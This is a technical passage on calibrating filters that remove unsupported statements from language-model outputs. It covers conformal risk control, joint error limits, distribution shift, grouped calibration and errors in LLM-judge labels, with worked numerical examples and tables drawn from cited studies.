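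They also tried setting the two thresholds separately, giving each half of the limit and half of the permitted failure probability. This is valid because any omission that the combination misses must fall below at least one threshold, so the two losses together cannot exceed the full limit. On doctor-patient conversations, this method showed clinicians 65% of the source sentences, compared with 29% when the thresholds were calibrated as a pair. On chest X-ray reports it did better, showing 15% compared with 26% for paired calibration.

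Halving the limits would not control the FDR. If one checker keeps 95 supported and 5 unsupported statements, and a second checker then rejects 85 of the supported ones and none of the unsupported ones, a third of the remaining statements are unsupported.

### Testing both limits together

When a reviewer handles the statements that score between two thresholds, the developer can run the two single-limit procedures separately, because each guarantee concerns a different group of statements. Guarantees that hold on average need no adjustment. If each guarantee may fail for up to 5% of calibration sets, at least one may fail for up to 10%, so for both to hold for 95% of calibration sets, the developer has to run each procedure at 97.5%.

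The same split can produce a single threshold. The developer tests the FDR from the strictest threshold downwards and the FNR from the most lenient threshold upwards, using half of δ for each. If the two certified ranges overlap, any threshold in the overlap meets both limits with probability at least 1 − δ.

*Learn Then Test* avoids splitting δ between the limits. At each candidate threshold, the null hypothesis is that at least one limit is broken. Angelopoulos and colleagues compute a p-value for each limit and use the larger one. If the true FNR is too high, for example, the larger p-value can fall below a given level only if the FNR p-value does too, and the probability of that is at most that level. The same argument works for any number of limits.

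The table below uses invented results for 500 calibration responses, with both limits at 10%, δ = 0.05 and the plain Hoeffding formula:

| Threshold | Observed loss of supported statements | Observed unsupported share | p-value for FNR | p-value for FDR | Larger p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 7% | 0.002 | 0.407 | 0.407 |
| 0.6 | 3% | 4% | 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 0.7 | 4% | 3% | 0.027 | 0.007 | 0.027 |
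| 0.8 | 7% | 2% | 0.407 | 0.002 | 0.407 |

At the full level of 0.05, the thresholds 0.6 and 0.7 can both pass. With δ split in half, each p-value must be at most 0.025. Then no threshold below 0.7 passes the FDR test and none above 0.6 passes the FNR test, so no threshold passes both.

Using the larger p-value has a practical drawback. Fixed-sequence testing stops at the first failure, and here both ends of the range fail, because the strictest threshold removes nearly every supported statement and the most lenient keeps nearly every unsupported one. The developer therefore needs a good guess at where to start, made without the data used for the tests. Without such a guess, splitting δ looks safer. With 500 responses and the plain Hoeffding formula, splitting δ lowers the highest observed share that passes a 10% limit only slightly, from 4.5% to 3.9%.

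Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the rule on an image classifier that first rejects images unlike its training data and then gives a set of possible labels for the rest. They allowed it to reject at most 5% of ordinary images and to miss the true label for at most 1% of those it accepted. With 8,000 calibration images and about a million pairs of thresholds, they used graphical testing, in which the share of δ assigned to a pair is reassigned to its neighbours if the pair passes. One version broke a limit in 10% of random splits, the maximum allowed by the chosen δ of 10%. The classifier also rejected over 99% of images from a different dataset.

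*BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to a question-answering system that searches for documents only when the model's first answer looks uncertain, and declines to answer if the second also looks uncertain. The two limits apply to the error rate among accepted answers and the share of questions that trigger a search. Jia, Ye and colleagues set aside 40% of the calibration examples to find a starting point. When they limited only the error rate, calibrating the two stages separately, with δ split between them, often left no usable pair of thresholds at strict limits, while testing the pairs jointly still found some.

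Error rates among accepted answers are harder to handle than the FDR because the number of accepted answers is random. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) addresses the case where a developer chooses two thresholds after seeing the calibration results and wants a joint guarantee for the error rate and the acceptance rate. For guarantees that hold on average, *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) takes a rule that already meets several limits and relaxes it to use up any slack left in them. This method cannot help when no rule meets all the limits, as in the 1,000-statement example.

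### How much a system has to withhold

A June 2026 paper calculates the least that a system must withhold to meet an error limit, however good its scores are. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, considers systems that accept or reject whole outputs. Let μ be the average loss over all outputs, M the largest possible loss, and α the limit on the average loss among accepted outputs. If μ is above α, the system must withhold at least a share

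(μ − α) ÷ (M − α)

of its outputs. The proof takes one step. If the system accepts a share p, the accepted outputs contribute at most αp to the overall average and the withheld ones at most M(1 − p). So μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p), and solving for 1 − p gives the bound.

When every output is either right or wrong, M is 1 and the bound gives the 17% calculated earlier for GPT-4's mathematical solutions, a figure that more calibration data cannot lower.

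The same arithmetic works for pooled statements. In the 1,000-statement example, 20% are unsupported and the limit is 5%, so any filter has to withhold at least 158 statements. With perfect scores, all 158 would be unsupported and the FNR would be zero. The threshold of 0.9 withholds 380, and the extra 222 are due to imperfect ranking. Kotte calls this part the ordering gap. (A third part, the dispersion gap, appears when too few outputs have the maximum loss.) The conflict between the two limits therefore comes entirely from the scores, and a perfect scorer could always meet both.

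Kotte tested six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets, which covered extracting names from text, filling in structured records, answering questions and multiple-choice exams. The experiments combined these with up to six confidence scores and limits from 5% to 20%, for 716 combinations in all. A combination counted as certified if a test found a threshold that met the limit with 90% confidence. The last column below is an added calculation of how many accepted outputs, all without error, each test needs before it can pass at a 10% limit:

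| Test | Combinations certified | Error-free outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 (7.1%) | 150 |
| Empirical Bernstein, which uses the observed variance | 72 (10.1%) | 71 |
| Betting, which certifies if an imaginary gambler's stake grows tenfold | 80 (11.2%) | 49 |

None of the certified combinations exceeded its limit on the main test split. Most of these combinations came from structured records, where the average loss was 3%. Natural Questions had an average loss of 80%. Its bound at a 10% limit is 78%, and no test certified anything even at 20%. At a looser limit of 40%, the best test certified 28% of the combinations for extracting names and 13% for answering questions.

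Kotte attributes the low numbers to the high average losses, but the search procedure probably contributed. It starts with the strictest threshold that accepts at least 20 outputs and stops at the first failure. As the last column shows, 20 perfect outputs are too few for any of the tests at a limit of 10% or 20%. Some combinations may therefore have failed on the first test even though a more lenient threshold would have passed. The bound does not have this problem and is a quick check to make before labelling a large calibration set.

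"Impossible" also overstates what the bound shows, since a system can still meet its limit by withholding enough outputs. The failures were more serious when Kotte calibrated the threshold on one dataset and applied it to another. Of 16 such transfers, 14 exceeded a 10% limit. The average loss on the new datasets was between 40% and 84%, so only a system that withheld at least a third of its outputs could have met the limit.

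### Missed hallucinations and missed omissions

*CARE* adds a limit on missed hallucinations to the limit on missed omissions described earlier. A language model scores how well the source supports each sentence of a medical summary, and the system red-flags sentences with low scores. Conformal risk control sets the threshold so that, on average, at most 15% of documents contain an unflagged hallucinated sentence. The omission limit is also 15%.

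These two limits can never conflict. Flagging more summary sentences reduces the first error, showing more source sentences reduces the second, and flagging everything meets both limits. The system doesn't limit false alarms, which take up the clinician's time. In a text filter, however, a false alarm deletes a correct statement, so the filter's two limits conflict.

On the five test datasets, Bedi and colleagues found an unflagged hallucination in 5.7% to 12.8% of documents, while the system flagged 8% to 24% of summary sentences. When they instead rejected whole summaries under the same limit, they had to reject 28% to 84% of them.

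The guarantees are separate, and together they do not guarantee that 85% of documents are free of both problems. The omission limit applies to an average share, so a document can be well within it and still have an omission that nobody sees, as happened in 56% to 94% of the long documents.

A limit on unflagged errors does not limit errors in the final summary, which also depend on how the reviewer responds to the flags. In a small study, three clinicians completed 75 reviews, about half with *CARE*'s flags. With the flags, the share of omissions that either the clinician highlighted or the system showed rose from 50% to 79%, and the reviews took no longer. But this measure counts a flag as a success even if the clinician ignored it. The clinicians themselves highlighted 60% of omissions with the flags and 50% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. They also edited hallucinated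 sentences at about the same rate whether or not the system had flagged them.

### Two stages that protect correct answers

A two-stage method does not resolve the conflict if both stages limit the same kind of error, though it may appear to. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) has a model write several short answers to a question and then discards the doubtful ones. The first stage uses the exact binomial bound to find the smallest number of answers that includes a correct one for all but a share α of questions. If even the maximum number is not enough, the method produces no answers for that α.

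The second stage uses only the calibration questions for which the model wrote at least one correct answer. Conformal risk control sets an uncertainty threshold so that filtering removes every correct answer for at most a share β of such questions. A question ends up without a correct answer if either stage fails, so the combined limit is

α + (1 − α)β = α + β − αβ.

With α = 5% and β = 10%, this is 14.5%. On the TriviaQA question set, the observed rate averaged between 12.5% and 13.8% for five models.

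The paper says the combined limit holds for nearly all calibration sets. The first stage has a guarantee of that kind, but the second stage uses conformal risk control, which guarantees its limit only on average. The results are consistent with a combined limit that holds only on average. For OpenChat-3.5, the average was 13.8% with a spread of about 1.6 points between runs, so perhaps three runs in ten exceeded the 14.5% limit. Noise in the test questions accounts for some of the spread.

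Neither stage limits how many wrong answers remain. A final set with one correct answer and nine wrong ones counts as a success. Similarly, a filter with only an FNR limit can keep most of the unsupported statements.

### Limiting the number of false statements

Fisch and colleagues limit the number of false items instead of their share, then try to include as many correct items as possible. Their main example is drug discovery, where a program searches for molecules with a useful property and a laboratory tests them. Each false candidate wastes one experiment, so limiting their number limits the wasted experiments. They avoid the FDR because most searches have few correct answers, so an FDR limit would often leave the list empty.

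A count is also easier to control, because removing a supported statement can raise the FDR but never the number of unsupported statements. Conformal risk control therefore applies directly, with the largest possible count replacing the 1 added in its formula. With 199 calibration responses of up to ten statements each and a limit of one unsupported statement per response, the filtered calibration responses may contain at most 200 − 10 = 190 unsupported statements in total, an average of 0.95 per response.

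Fisch and colleagues train a small neural network to estimate how many items in a candidate set are false. Instead of applying one cut-off to every item's score, they add items from the top of the ranking and stop when the estimate passes a calibrated value. In a second version, the user limits the probability of more than k false items. Setting k to zero limits the whole-response error.

If the 1,000 statements in the example came from 100 responses of ten statements each, a threshold of 0.5 would leave an average of one unsupported statement per response and remove 5% of the supported ones. This would meet both an average limit of one false statement per response and the 10% FNR limit, without a reviewer. But 11.6% of the remaining statements would still be unsupported, and one false statement among three would count the same as one among thirty. A limit on the count makes most sense when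 each false statement does about the same harm however much correct text surrounds it, as a wrong drug dose might.

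## Similar data, unlike topics and changed conditions

A filter can meet its error limits in every test and still exceed them in use, because its guarantees assume that the calibration responses and the new ones are exchangeable. Nothing that affects the scores or the labels may differ systematically between calibration and use. The prompts must have the same mix of topics and difficulty. The same model must write the answers with the same settings, the same search system must supply the source texts, and the same splitter and scorer must process the results. These conditions are easy to break by accident, such as when a search index adds new pages or a provider updates a model without renaming it.

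Even a minor change in a model's settings between calibration and use can raise the error rate. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. For each question, split conformal prediction produced a set of answers that should include the right one 90% of the time. They kept the models and the type of question the same but varied the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible answers, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. In use, the models ran with 4-bit numbers and a temperature of 0.5. When calibration used the same settings, the sets included the right answer 90.2% of the time. When it used the other eleven combinations of settings, the average was 63.9% and the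 worst was 50.8%.

A likely reason is that a low temperature gives even more probability to the model's most probable answer. If that answer is wrong, the right one gets almost no probability and falls below a cut-off chosen at a higher temperature. The effect varied across models and datasets, and some mismatches made the sets too cautious. Changing the topic or the model that writes the answers can cause similar failures. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) reports a 14.8% error rate against a 5% limit after calibration on a different kind of mathematics problem. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* found factuality below target when GPT-4 had written the calibration answers and a smaller model wrote the new ones.

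Developers have to keep the calibration set out of the scorer's training, and they should not use it to choose between scorers either. If they try twenty scorers and pick the one that keeps the most text after calibration, its lead is probably partly luck, and its threshold will tend to be too lenient for new responses.

The calibration set also cannot show whether the threshold works on new data. With 99 responses and a 10% limit on whole-response error, the threshold is chosen so that exactly 90 of those responses pass. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) therefore calls for a separate audit set, which the developer labels but does not use for calibration.

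### A thousand statements from twenty responses

Statements in the same response tend to be right or wrong together, so a calibration set of 1,000 statements from 20 responses contains much less information than 1,000 independent statements.

Suppose each response has 50 statements, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of two statements in the same response. For estimating an error rate, the set is worth about 1,000 ÷ (1 + 49ρ) independent statements. The last column below shows the resulting standard error when the true rate is 10%:

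| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent statements | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.9 points |
| 0.05 | 290 | 1.8 points |
| 0.2 | 93 | 3.1 points |
| 1 | 20 | 6.7 points |

Even a weak correlation of ρ = 0.05 removes more than two thirds of the information. The developer rarely knows ρ, but doesn't need to estimate it if the response is treated as the exchangeable unit.

Hierarchical conformal prediction adapts conformal prediction to grouped data. As Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, it gives every calibration group the same total weight, regardless of its size, and reserves an equal weight for the new group. If the groups are 20 calibration responses, each has a weight of 1/21. To keep the chance of removing a supported statement within 10%, the filter may remove an average of at most 5.5% of the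 supported statements in each calibration response. Conformal risk control sets the same limit. With 1,000 independent supported statements, the limit would be 9.9%.

Sometimes the exchangeable unit is larger than a response. If 200 calibration questions concern ten medical guidelines, and the filter will later handle questions about new guidelines, the exchangeable unit is the guideline, and the calibration set has only ten. A developer might label a few questions about a new guideline before running the filter on the rest. Ordinary hierarchical conformal prediction can't use those labels, because the number of labelled questions in the new group isn't determined in the same way as the sizes of the old groups. Mallick and colleagues restore the symmetry by giving the new group the size of a randomly chosen old group and leaving that old group out of the calibration. Their proof assumes that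 a group's size is unrelated to its content, an assumption that would fail if, say, harder guidelines attracted more questions.

### How an average hides a bad topic

A marginal guarantee limits only the average error. Suppose that common topics make up 90% of prompts and have an error rate of 5%, while rare topics make up the other 10% and have an error rate of 55%. The average is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%, so the filter meets a 10% limit, but anyone who asks about a rare topic is more likely than not to get an error. The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If rare topics grew to 20% of prompts, it would rise to 15%, even though the error rate for each topic stayed the same.

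Differences in real data are smaller than this but still substantial. Rubashevskii and colleagues calibrated one threshold on answers from eight categories, aiming for 80% of filtered answers to contain no false claims. For Gemma 3 12B, 88% of filtered answers about movies contained no false claims, compared with 65% of those about artworks.

Without further assumptions, no useful filter can guarantee a low error rate for every individual prompt. Suppose a filter guaranteed a 90% chance of an error-free output for each prompt, whatever the data looked like. Imagine a group of prompts so rare that the calibration set almost certainly contains none of them, and for which every statement is unsupported but gets the highest possible score. The calibration data would look the same whether or not this group existed, so the filter would have to behave the same way in both cases. To meet the guarantee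 if the group does exist, it must return nothing for those prompts at least 90% of the time. Any sufficiently rare prompts could form such a group, so the filter would have to do this for almost all prompts.

This argument does not apply to a prompt that recurs often enough to have its own calibration set. It also does not apply if the developer assumes that similar prompts have similar error rates, but then the guarantee is only as reliable as that assumption.

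### A separate threshold for each group

A developer can instead divide prompts into groups and calibrate each group separately. The same ranking argument applies within each group, so the limit holds for every group. Responses only need to be exchangeable with others in their own group, so the mix of groups can change. The developer can also label more responses about rare topics, which would break the exchangeability assumption behind a single threshold.

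The groups can depend on the prompt, the response or both, but it must be possible to identify the group before any labels are available. For example, *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* sorts responses by a risk index that rises with length, lists, numbers and words such as "always", and falls when the text cites evidence.

The drawback is the number of labels needed. If 1,000 calibration responses include 100 on rare topics, the threshold for those topics is based on only those 100. Eight topics in five languages make 40 groups, which would need 4,000 labels at 100 per group.

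Rubashevskii and colleagues found that a single threshold for Gemma's answers was stricter than necessary for movies and too lenient for artworks. Using a separate threshold for each topic brought the share of answers without false claims to 80% for both.

### Thresholds and error levels that depend on the prompt

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, replace the single threshold with a formula based on features of the prompt and response. Each calibration response has a lowest safe threshold, the score of its highest-scoring unsupported statement. For a 10% error limit, their method uses quantile regression to predict a cut-off at or above the safe thresholds of about 90% of similar responses. The regression minimizes a loss that adds 0.9 for each unit by which a safe threshold exceeds the predicted cut-off and 0.1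 for each unit by which it falls short. This loss is smallest when 90% of the safe thresholds are at or below the cut-off.

The fit must also include the new response, or the ranking argument would fail. Its safe threshold is unknown, so the method tries possible values and uses the largest one that does not exceed the cut-off fitted with that value. If the only feature is a constant, the result is essentially the ordinary quantile. With an indicator for each group, the error limit holds in every group, even if the groups overlap. It also holds when the mix of prompts changes, provided weights built from the chosen features can describe the change. The exact version adds a small random element to the cut-off, so running the filter twice on one response could give different outputs.

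They tested this on short biographies that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote of people with Wikipedia pages, using 5,890 of them for calibration. The claim scores were poor, so they allowed up to three false claims per biography instead of none. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with how many people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Conditional calibration kept the error rate close to the target at every level of popularity, by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. Only 1.5% of the subjects had fewer than 100 views in the month measured, so the result for that group is based on about 90 calibration biographies.

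The second idea is to let the error level vary between prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer to "How often is a shingles vaccine required?" loses almost all its content if the filtered answer must have a 90% chance of containing no false claims. The adaptive method keeps nearly the whole answer, but the stated probability that it contains no false claims is only 63%. The method uses separate data to learn how far to lower this probability so that about 70% of claims survive, then calibrates with the learned levels. This differs from choosing a limit after seeing the p-scores, because the rule that sets the level is fixed before calibration. The stated probabilities are guaranteed to be accurate on average. For example, among similar prompts with stated probabilities between 70% and 80%, between 70% and 80% of the answers are free of false claims.

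On medical questions, Cherian and colleagues used 1,421 responses to learn the adaptive levels and combine four claim scores into one, and another 2,354 for calibration. At a fixed 90% level, the combined score raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%. With adaptive levels, the filter kept at least 70% of the claims in most answers, and the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%. A reader can use these probabilities to decide which answers to check. But an answer with a 63% chance of being correct still needs checking, so adaptive levels don't help a developer who has to meet a fixed limit.

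### The multi-model method of February 2026

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* keeps the limit fixed and tries to retain more text by using better scores. Its method, MACI, takes a weighted average of three language models' estimates of the probability that each claim is true. It uses separate data to choose the weights for each group of prompts, so that few false claims pass while most true ones do.

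MACI also changes the filtering rule. It sorts the claims from most to least probable and keeps adding claims until the next one would push the running product of their probabilities below a calibrated threshold. If the probabilities were accurate and the claims independent, the product would be the chance that everything kept is true. In the ten-statement example, the highest scores are 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.86. The product of the first four is 0.77 and that of the first five is 0.66, so a threshold of 0.75 keeps four statements. If all ten scored 0.90, the filter would keep only two, because 0.9³ is 0.73. An ordinary threshold of 0.85 on each score would keep all ten, despite a 65% chance that at least one was false.

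The researchers drew 2,000 responses from each of three datasets, with 1,500 for calibration and 500 for testing. Each division into groups had three groups, so a threshold rested on about 500 responses on average. The table shows the share of claims kept when the target was for 80% of filtered responses to contain no false claim:

| Dataset | Single threshold | Conditional calibration, fixed level | MACI |
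|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| Biographies | 2% | 19% | 43% |
| Questions from experts | 13% | 18% | 45% |

At a 90% target, MACI kept 50% of medical claims and 25% of biographical ones. It also distributed errors more evenly across risk groups than a single threshold did. At an 80% target, the single threshold left 84% of the least risky medical answers free of false claims but only 73% of the riskiest, while MACI achieved 79% to 80% in every group. The researchers also tested conditional calibration with adaptive levels, chosen to keep about as many biographical claims as MACI did at a 90% target. Only 72% of its outputs were free of false claims, compared with 90% for MACI.

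MACI's gains over the single threshold probably depend partly on how the comparison was set up. On the questions from experts, 91% of the single threshold's responses were error-free whether the target was 80%, 90% or 95%, which suggests that many claims had tied scores that the threshold could not separate. MACI also benefited from using three large models. But it still kept the most text when all the methods used the same simple score, so its filtering rule and separate thresholds appear to help as well.

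MACI's guarantee requires exchangeability only within each group. The proof uses the usual formula with n + 1, but the printed algorithm uses n. The difference is negligible for 500 responses. In a group of 20 with a 90% target, however, the algorithm would choose the 18th smallest score instead of the 19th, giving a success rate of 18/21, or about 86%.

### The prompt-adaptive correction of April 2026

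Rubashevskii and colleagues adjust the threshold to the prompt without needing predefined groups. An embedding model turns each prompt into 768 numbers, which a standard compression method reduces to 32. A small neural network learns to use those 32 numbers to predict a cut-off that would be safe for most responses to similar prompts. The filter divides each claim's uncertainty score by this prediction and applies a single calibrated threshold to the results. If the network predicts a low cut-off for a topic, the division gives every claim on that topic a higher uncertainty score.

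The method needs two labelled sets, because the network must not learn from the responses that set the threshold. For each model they tested, the researchers had 300 responses in each of eight categories. They used 30% to train the network, 40% to calibrate and 30% to test. The table shows how far the share of error-free responses in a category was from the 80% target, averaged over the categories:

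| Method | Needs the category? | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | no | 3.6 points | 6.5 points |
| Prompt-adaptive correction | no | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| Conditional calibration | yes | 1.6 points | 2.1 points |
| Separate thresholds | yes | 0.3 points | 0.5 points |

The correction gives results close to those of separate thresholds without using the categories. But these figures are based on averages over 100 random splits. In a single split, a category's result typically differed from its average by 5 or 6 points with the correction, compared with 3 or 4 with the single threshold. Some of this variation is noise from small test sets, and some comes from the network. The test was also fairly easy, since prompts about cities and prompts about books form clearly separate clusters in the embedding.

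The correction moves deletions from one topic to another but barely changes their total number. For Mistral's answers, it removed 82.0% of the correct claims, versus 82.2% for the single threshold, and left an average of fewer than four claims per answer. Like the single threshold, the method has only a marginal guarantee, which requires ordinary exchangeability and holds however badly the network predicts. The evenness across topics was observed in experiments and may not carry over to other prompts.

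### When conditions change after calibration

Every method that copes with change replaces full exchangeability with a different assumption:

| Remedy | What has to hold instead | What it needs from the new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold for each group | Responses within a group remain exchangeable | The group of each new response |
| Strictest of the group thresholds | New responses come from the same groups, in any mix | Nothing |
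| Reweighting by likelihood ratios | Similar prompts still lead to the same scores and labels, and the ratios are accurate | Unlabelled prompts |
| Weighting by a domain classifier | New responses come from the same domains, and the classifier's probabilities are right on average | The new prompt |
| Deferring unfamiliar prompts | The detector catches every shift that matters | The new prompt |
| Periodic recalibration | Conditions stay the same until the next calibration | A new labelled set each time |
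| Updating after each response | Nothing about the data, but the limit covers only the long-run average | A label for each response |

Doula and Mühlhäuser apply the strictest-threshold idea to model settings. They calibrate a threshold for each combination of temperature and quantization, then use the strictest one. This threshold is valid for all of those combinations, but it is usually stricter than necessary.

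Reweighting is more precise. The likelihood ratio r(x) is how many times as common a prompt x is in use as it was during calibration. If rare topics make up 10% of calibration prompts but 40% of new ones, each rare prompt gets a weight of 4 and each common one a weight of 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or 0.67. The developer then takes a weighted quantile of the calibration scores, with the new prompt's own weight assigned to an infinitely high score. With the error rates from the earlier example, the old threshold would give 25% errors in the new mix, and reweighting would give a stricter threshold that returned the average to 10%.

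Unequal weights reduce the information in the data. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 1,000 calibration prompts in this example, it is 1,000² ÷ 2,000, or 500. If a few prompts had most of the weight, it could fall to a handful.

The ratios are hard to estimate for text. The usual method is to train a classifier to tell calibration prompts from new ones and convert its probabilities into ratios. With long, varied prompts, the classifier may separate the two sets easily, and the new prompt's weight can become so large that the filter has to remove everything. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the classifier on embeddings and replaces the new prompt's weight with the largest weight of any calibration prompt. This makes the result usable but weakens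 the guarantee, because the error rate can exceed its limit by an amount that depends on how much the scores differ between calibration and new prompts. Measuring that difference requires new labels.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. With a 90% coverage target, ordinary conformal prediction fell well short on some pairs for each of 16 language models, and for several models it fell short on more than half the pairs. Reweighting raised median coverage for every model, with the largest gains where the ordinary method had done worst, but it made the answer sets somewhat larger. The researchers have not tested the method on open-ended text.

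The researchers behind MACI did try reweighting in a text filter. They put medical questions with more reliable answers in the calibration set and those with less reliable answers in the test set, then resampled the calibration set according to estimated ratios. With a 90% target, the results were:

| Risk group | Error-free, uncorrected | Error-free, corrected | Claims kept, uncorrected | Claims kept, corrected |
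|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 85% | 93% | 57% | 35% |
| Medium | 82% | 94% | 55% | 27% |
| High | 88% | 89% | 39% | 38% |

The paper describes the shares of claims kept as comparable, but the share fell by half in the medium-risk group. After the correction, two of the three groups were still 4 to 5 percentage points below the 80% target.

Reweighting also does not correct for a new generator or scorer, because it assumes that a given prompt still leads to the same distribution of scores and labels. Replacing either model changes that distribution.

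### Unknown mixes of known topics

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) assumes that new prompts come from the same domains as the calibration data, but in unknown proportions. A classifier estimates the probability that a new prompt belongs to each domain, and the method weights that domain's calibration scores by this probability. Suppose two domains have 99 calibration responses each, and the classifier gives a new prompt a 70% chance of belonging to the first and 30% to the second. If a threshold is safe for 95 responses in the first domain and 80 in the second, its estimated success rate is 0.7 × 95/100 + 0.3 × 80/100 = 90.5%, which meets a 90% target.

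The study proves the guarantee for a perfect classifier and for one whose probabilities are right on average in every possible mix of domains. When domains overlap, the correct probabilities depend on the new mix, which is unknown. The second assumption is therefore most plausible when a prompt's domain is obvious, and the method then works much like setting a separate threshold for each domain.

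A variant needs no domain labels. It keeps only the calibration prompts most similar to the new prompt and gives more weight to the closest ones. The study tests this variant but does not prove a guarantee for it.

In the study's hallucination experiment, Llama 3 8B answered questions from TriviaQA and GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The calibration pool had 819 questions from each source, but the method used only those with hallucinated answers. The researchers then tested the detector on 100 random mixes of the two sources. With ordinary calibration, the share of hallucinations caught was close to the target on average but varied widely from mix to mix. Similarity weighting reduced this variation for all three uncertainty scores they tried. Trivia and word problems are very easy to tell apart, so the experiment provides little evidence about subtler changes,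 such as a shift from common diseases to rare ones.

### Unfamiliar prompts and recalibration

None of these weighting methods can help with a topic missing from the calibration set. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) describes a system that translates instructions into formal logic and defers unfamiliar ones instead of processing them. The system measures how unusual an instruction's embedding is and ranks the result against a set of typical instructions. This limits the share of typical instructions that it defers by mistake, but no test can detect every shift. A developer who adds such a step to a text filter should also apply it to the calibration prompts, because otherwise the calibration set would include unusual prompts that the filter never handles in use.

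After any change to the generator, scorer or labelling rules, the safest course is to label new responses and calibrate again. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* recommends this and notes that separate thresholds are not a general remedy.

Gradual change is harder to notice. A developer could label 100 new responses every month and recalibrate if at least 16 contain an error. With a true error rate of 10%, this would raise a false alarm in about 4% of months. But if the rate rose to 15%, the check would miss it in more than half of months. Detecting such a rise quickly takes several hundred labeled responses a month.

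Online conformal prediction updates the threshold after every labelled response instead. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) describes the standard rule. In a filter with a 10% limit on whole-response error, the rule would raise the threshold by 0.9η after an error and lower it by 0.1η after an error-free response, where η is a step size chosen by the developer. The threshold stays level on average only if one response in ten contains an error.

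This limits the long-run error rate without any assumption about the data. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a threshold above 1 removes every statement. The threshold therefore cannot keep rising, and the error rate cannot stay above one in ten. With η = 0.05, the error rate over 1,000 labelled responses is at most about 2 percentage points above the limit. But the errors may still cluster in one week or on one topic. Each update also needs a correct label quickly, which few text filters have, because someone would have to check every statement the filter kept.

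## Labels, splitting and rewriting

A filter's guarantee applies only to errors as the calibration labels define them. If a language model supplies the labels, calibration limits how often the filter disagrees with that model. That rate can differ considerably from the filter's true error rate.

Suppose a filter keeps 100 statements, and the judge, a language model that compares them with the source, labels 5 of them unsupported. The false discovery rate (FDR) appears to be 5%. If the judge wrongly labeled 4% of the other 95 as supported, another 3.8 statements are unsupported and the true rate is 8.8%. Whole-response error can rise even more, because one mislabeled statement can hide an error in an entire response.

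Judges also label some supported statements as unsupported, which affects the false negative rate (FNR). Suppose the source supports 100 statements but the judge labels only 90 of them as supported. A 10% limit on the FNR lets the filter remove 9 of those 90. The limit doesn't cover the other 10, so the filter may remove all of them if their entailment scores are low, making the true FNR 19%.

The judge's mistakes are most harmful when the scorer makes them too. If both accept a plausible but wrong date, the statement gets a high score and a "supported" label, so calibration counts one of the scorer's worst errors as a success. Shared mistakes are most likely when the two models belong to the same family.

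### How often judges are wrong

Rahali, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Verification*, filtered biographies that several language models had written together. GPT-4o labelled the claims against Wikipedia and GPT-5.1 audited the labels. The researchers then compared GPT-5.1's verdicts on 200 claims with human ones. The two agreed on 85% of the claims, and GPT-5.1 caught 19 of the 28 that humans considered unsupported. These figures imply the following counts:

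| | GPT-5.1: supported | GPT-5.1: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: supported | 151 | 21 | 172 |
| Humans: unsupported | 9 | 19 | 28 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Because the judge missed a third of the unsupported claims, Rahali and colleagues warn that their filter's true error rate may be higher than reported. However, GPT-5.1 also rejected 21 supported claims, so it labeled more claims unsupported overall than the humans did. The comparison is also only indirect evidence about the calibration labels, which came from GPT-4o.

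Almost all the errors of another judge, GPT-5-mini, were rejections of correct answers. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors, it agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers to TruthfulQA questions. It accepted only 0.46% of the wrong answers but rejected 8.5% of the right ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. The researchers had already discarded 147 answers that the judge first called hallucinated and then accepted on a second check, so its agreement on the full sample was probably lower.

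### Random mistakes make the filter stricter

Several studies have tested the effect of bad labels by flipping some at random. Atabuzzaman and colleagues did this to the calibration labels for LLaVA-1.5's image descriptions, then measured the FDR against the true labels:

| Labels flipped | Observed FDR | Descriptions left empty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 25% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 54% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 68% |
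| 15% | below 0.1% | 77% |

Most kept statements are supported, so randomly flipping labels adds more apparent errors than it hides. If 5 of 100 kept statements are unsupported, flipping 10% of the labels hides 0.5 unsupported statements on average and marks 9.5 supported ones as unsupported. The apparent share of unsupported statements rises from 5% to 14%, so calibration sets a stricter threshold.

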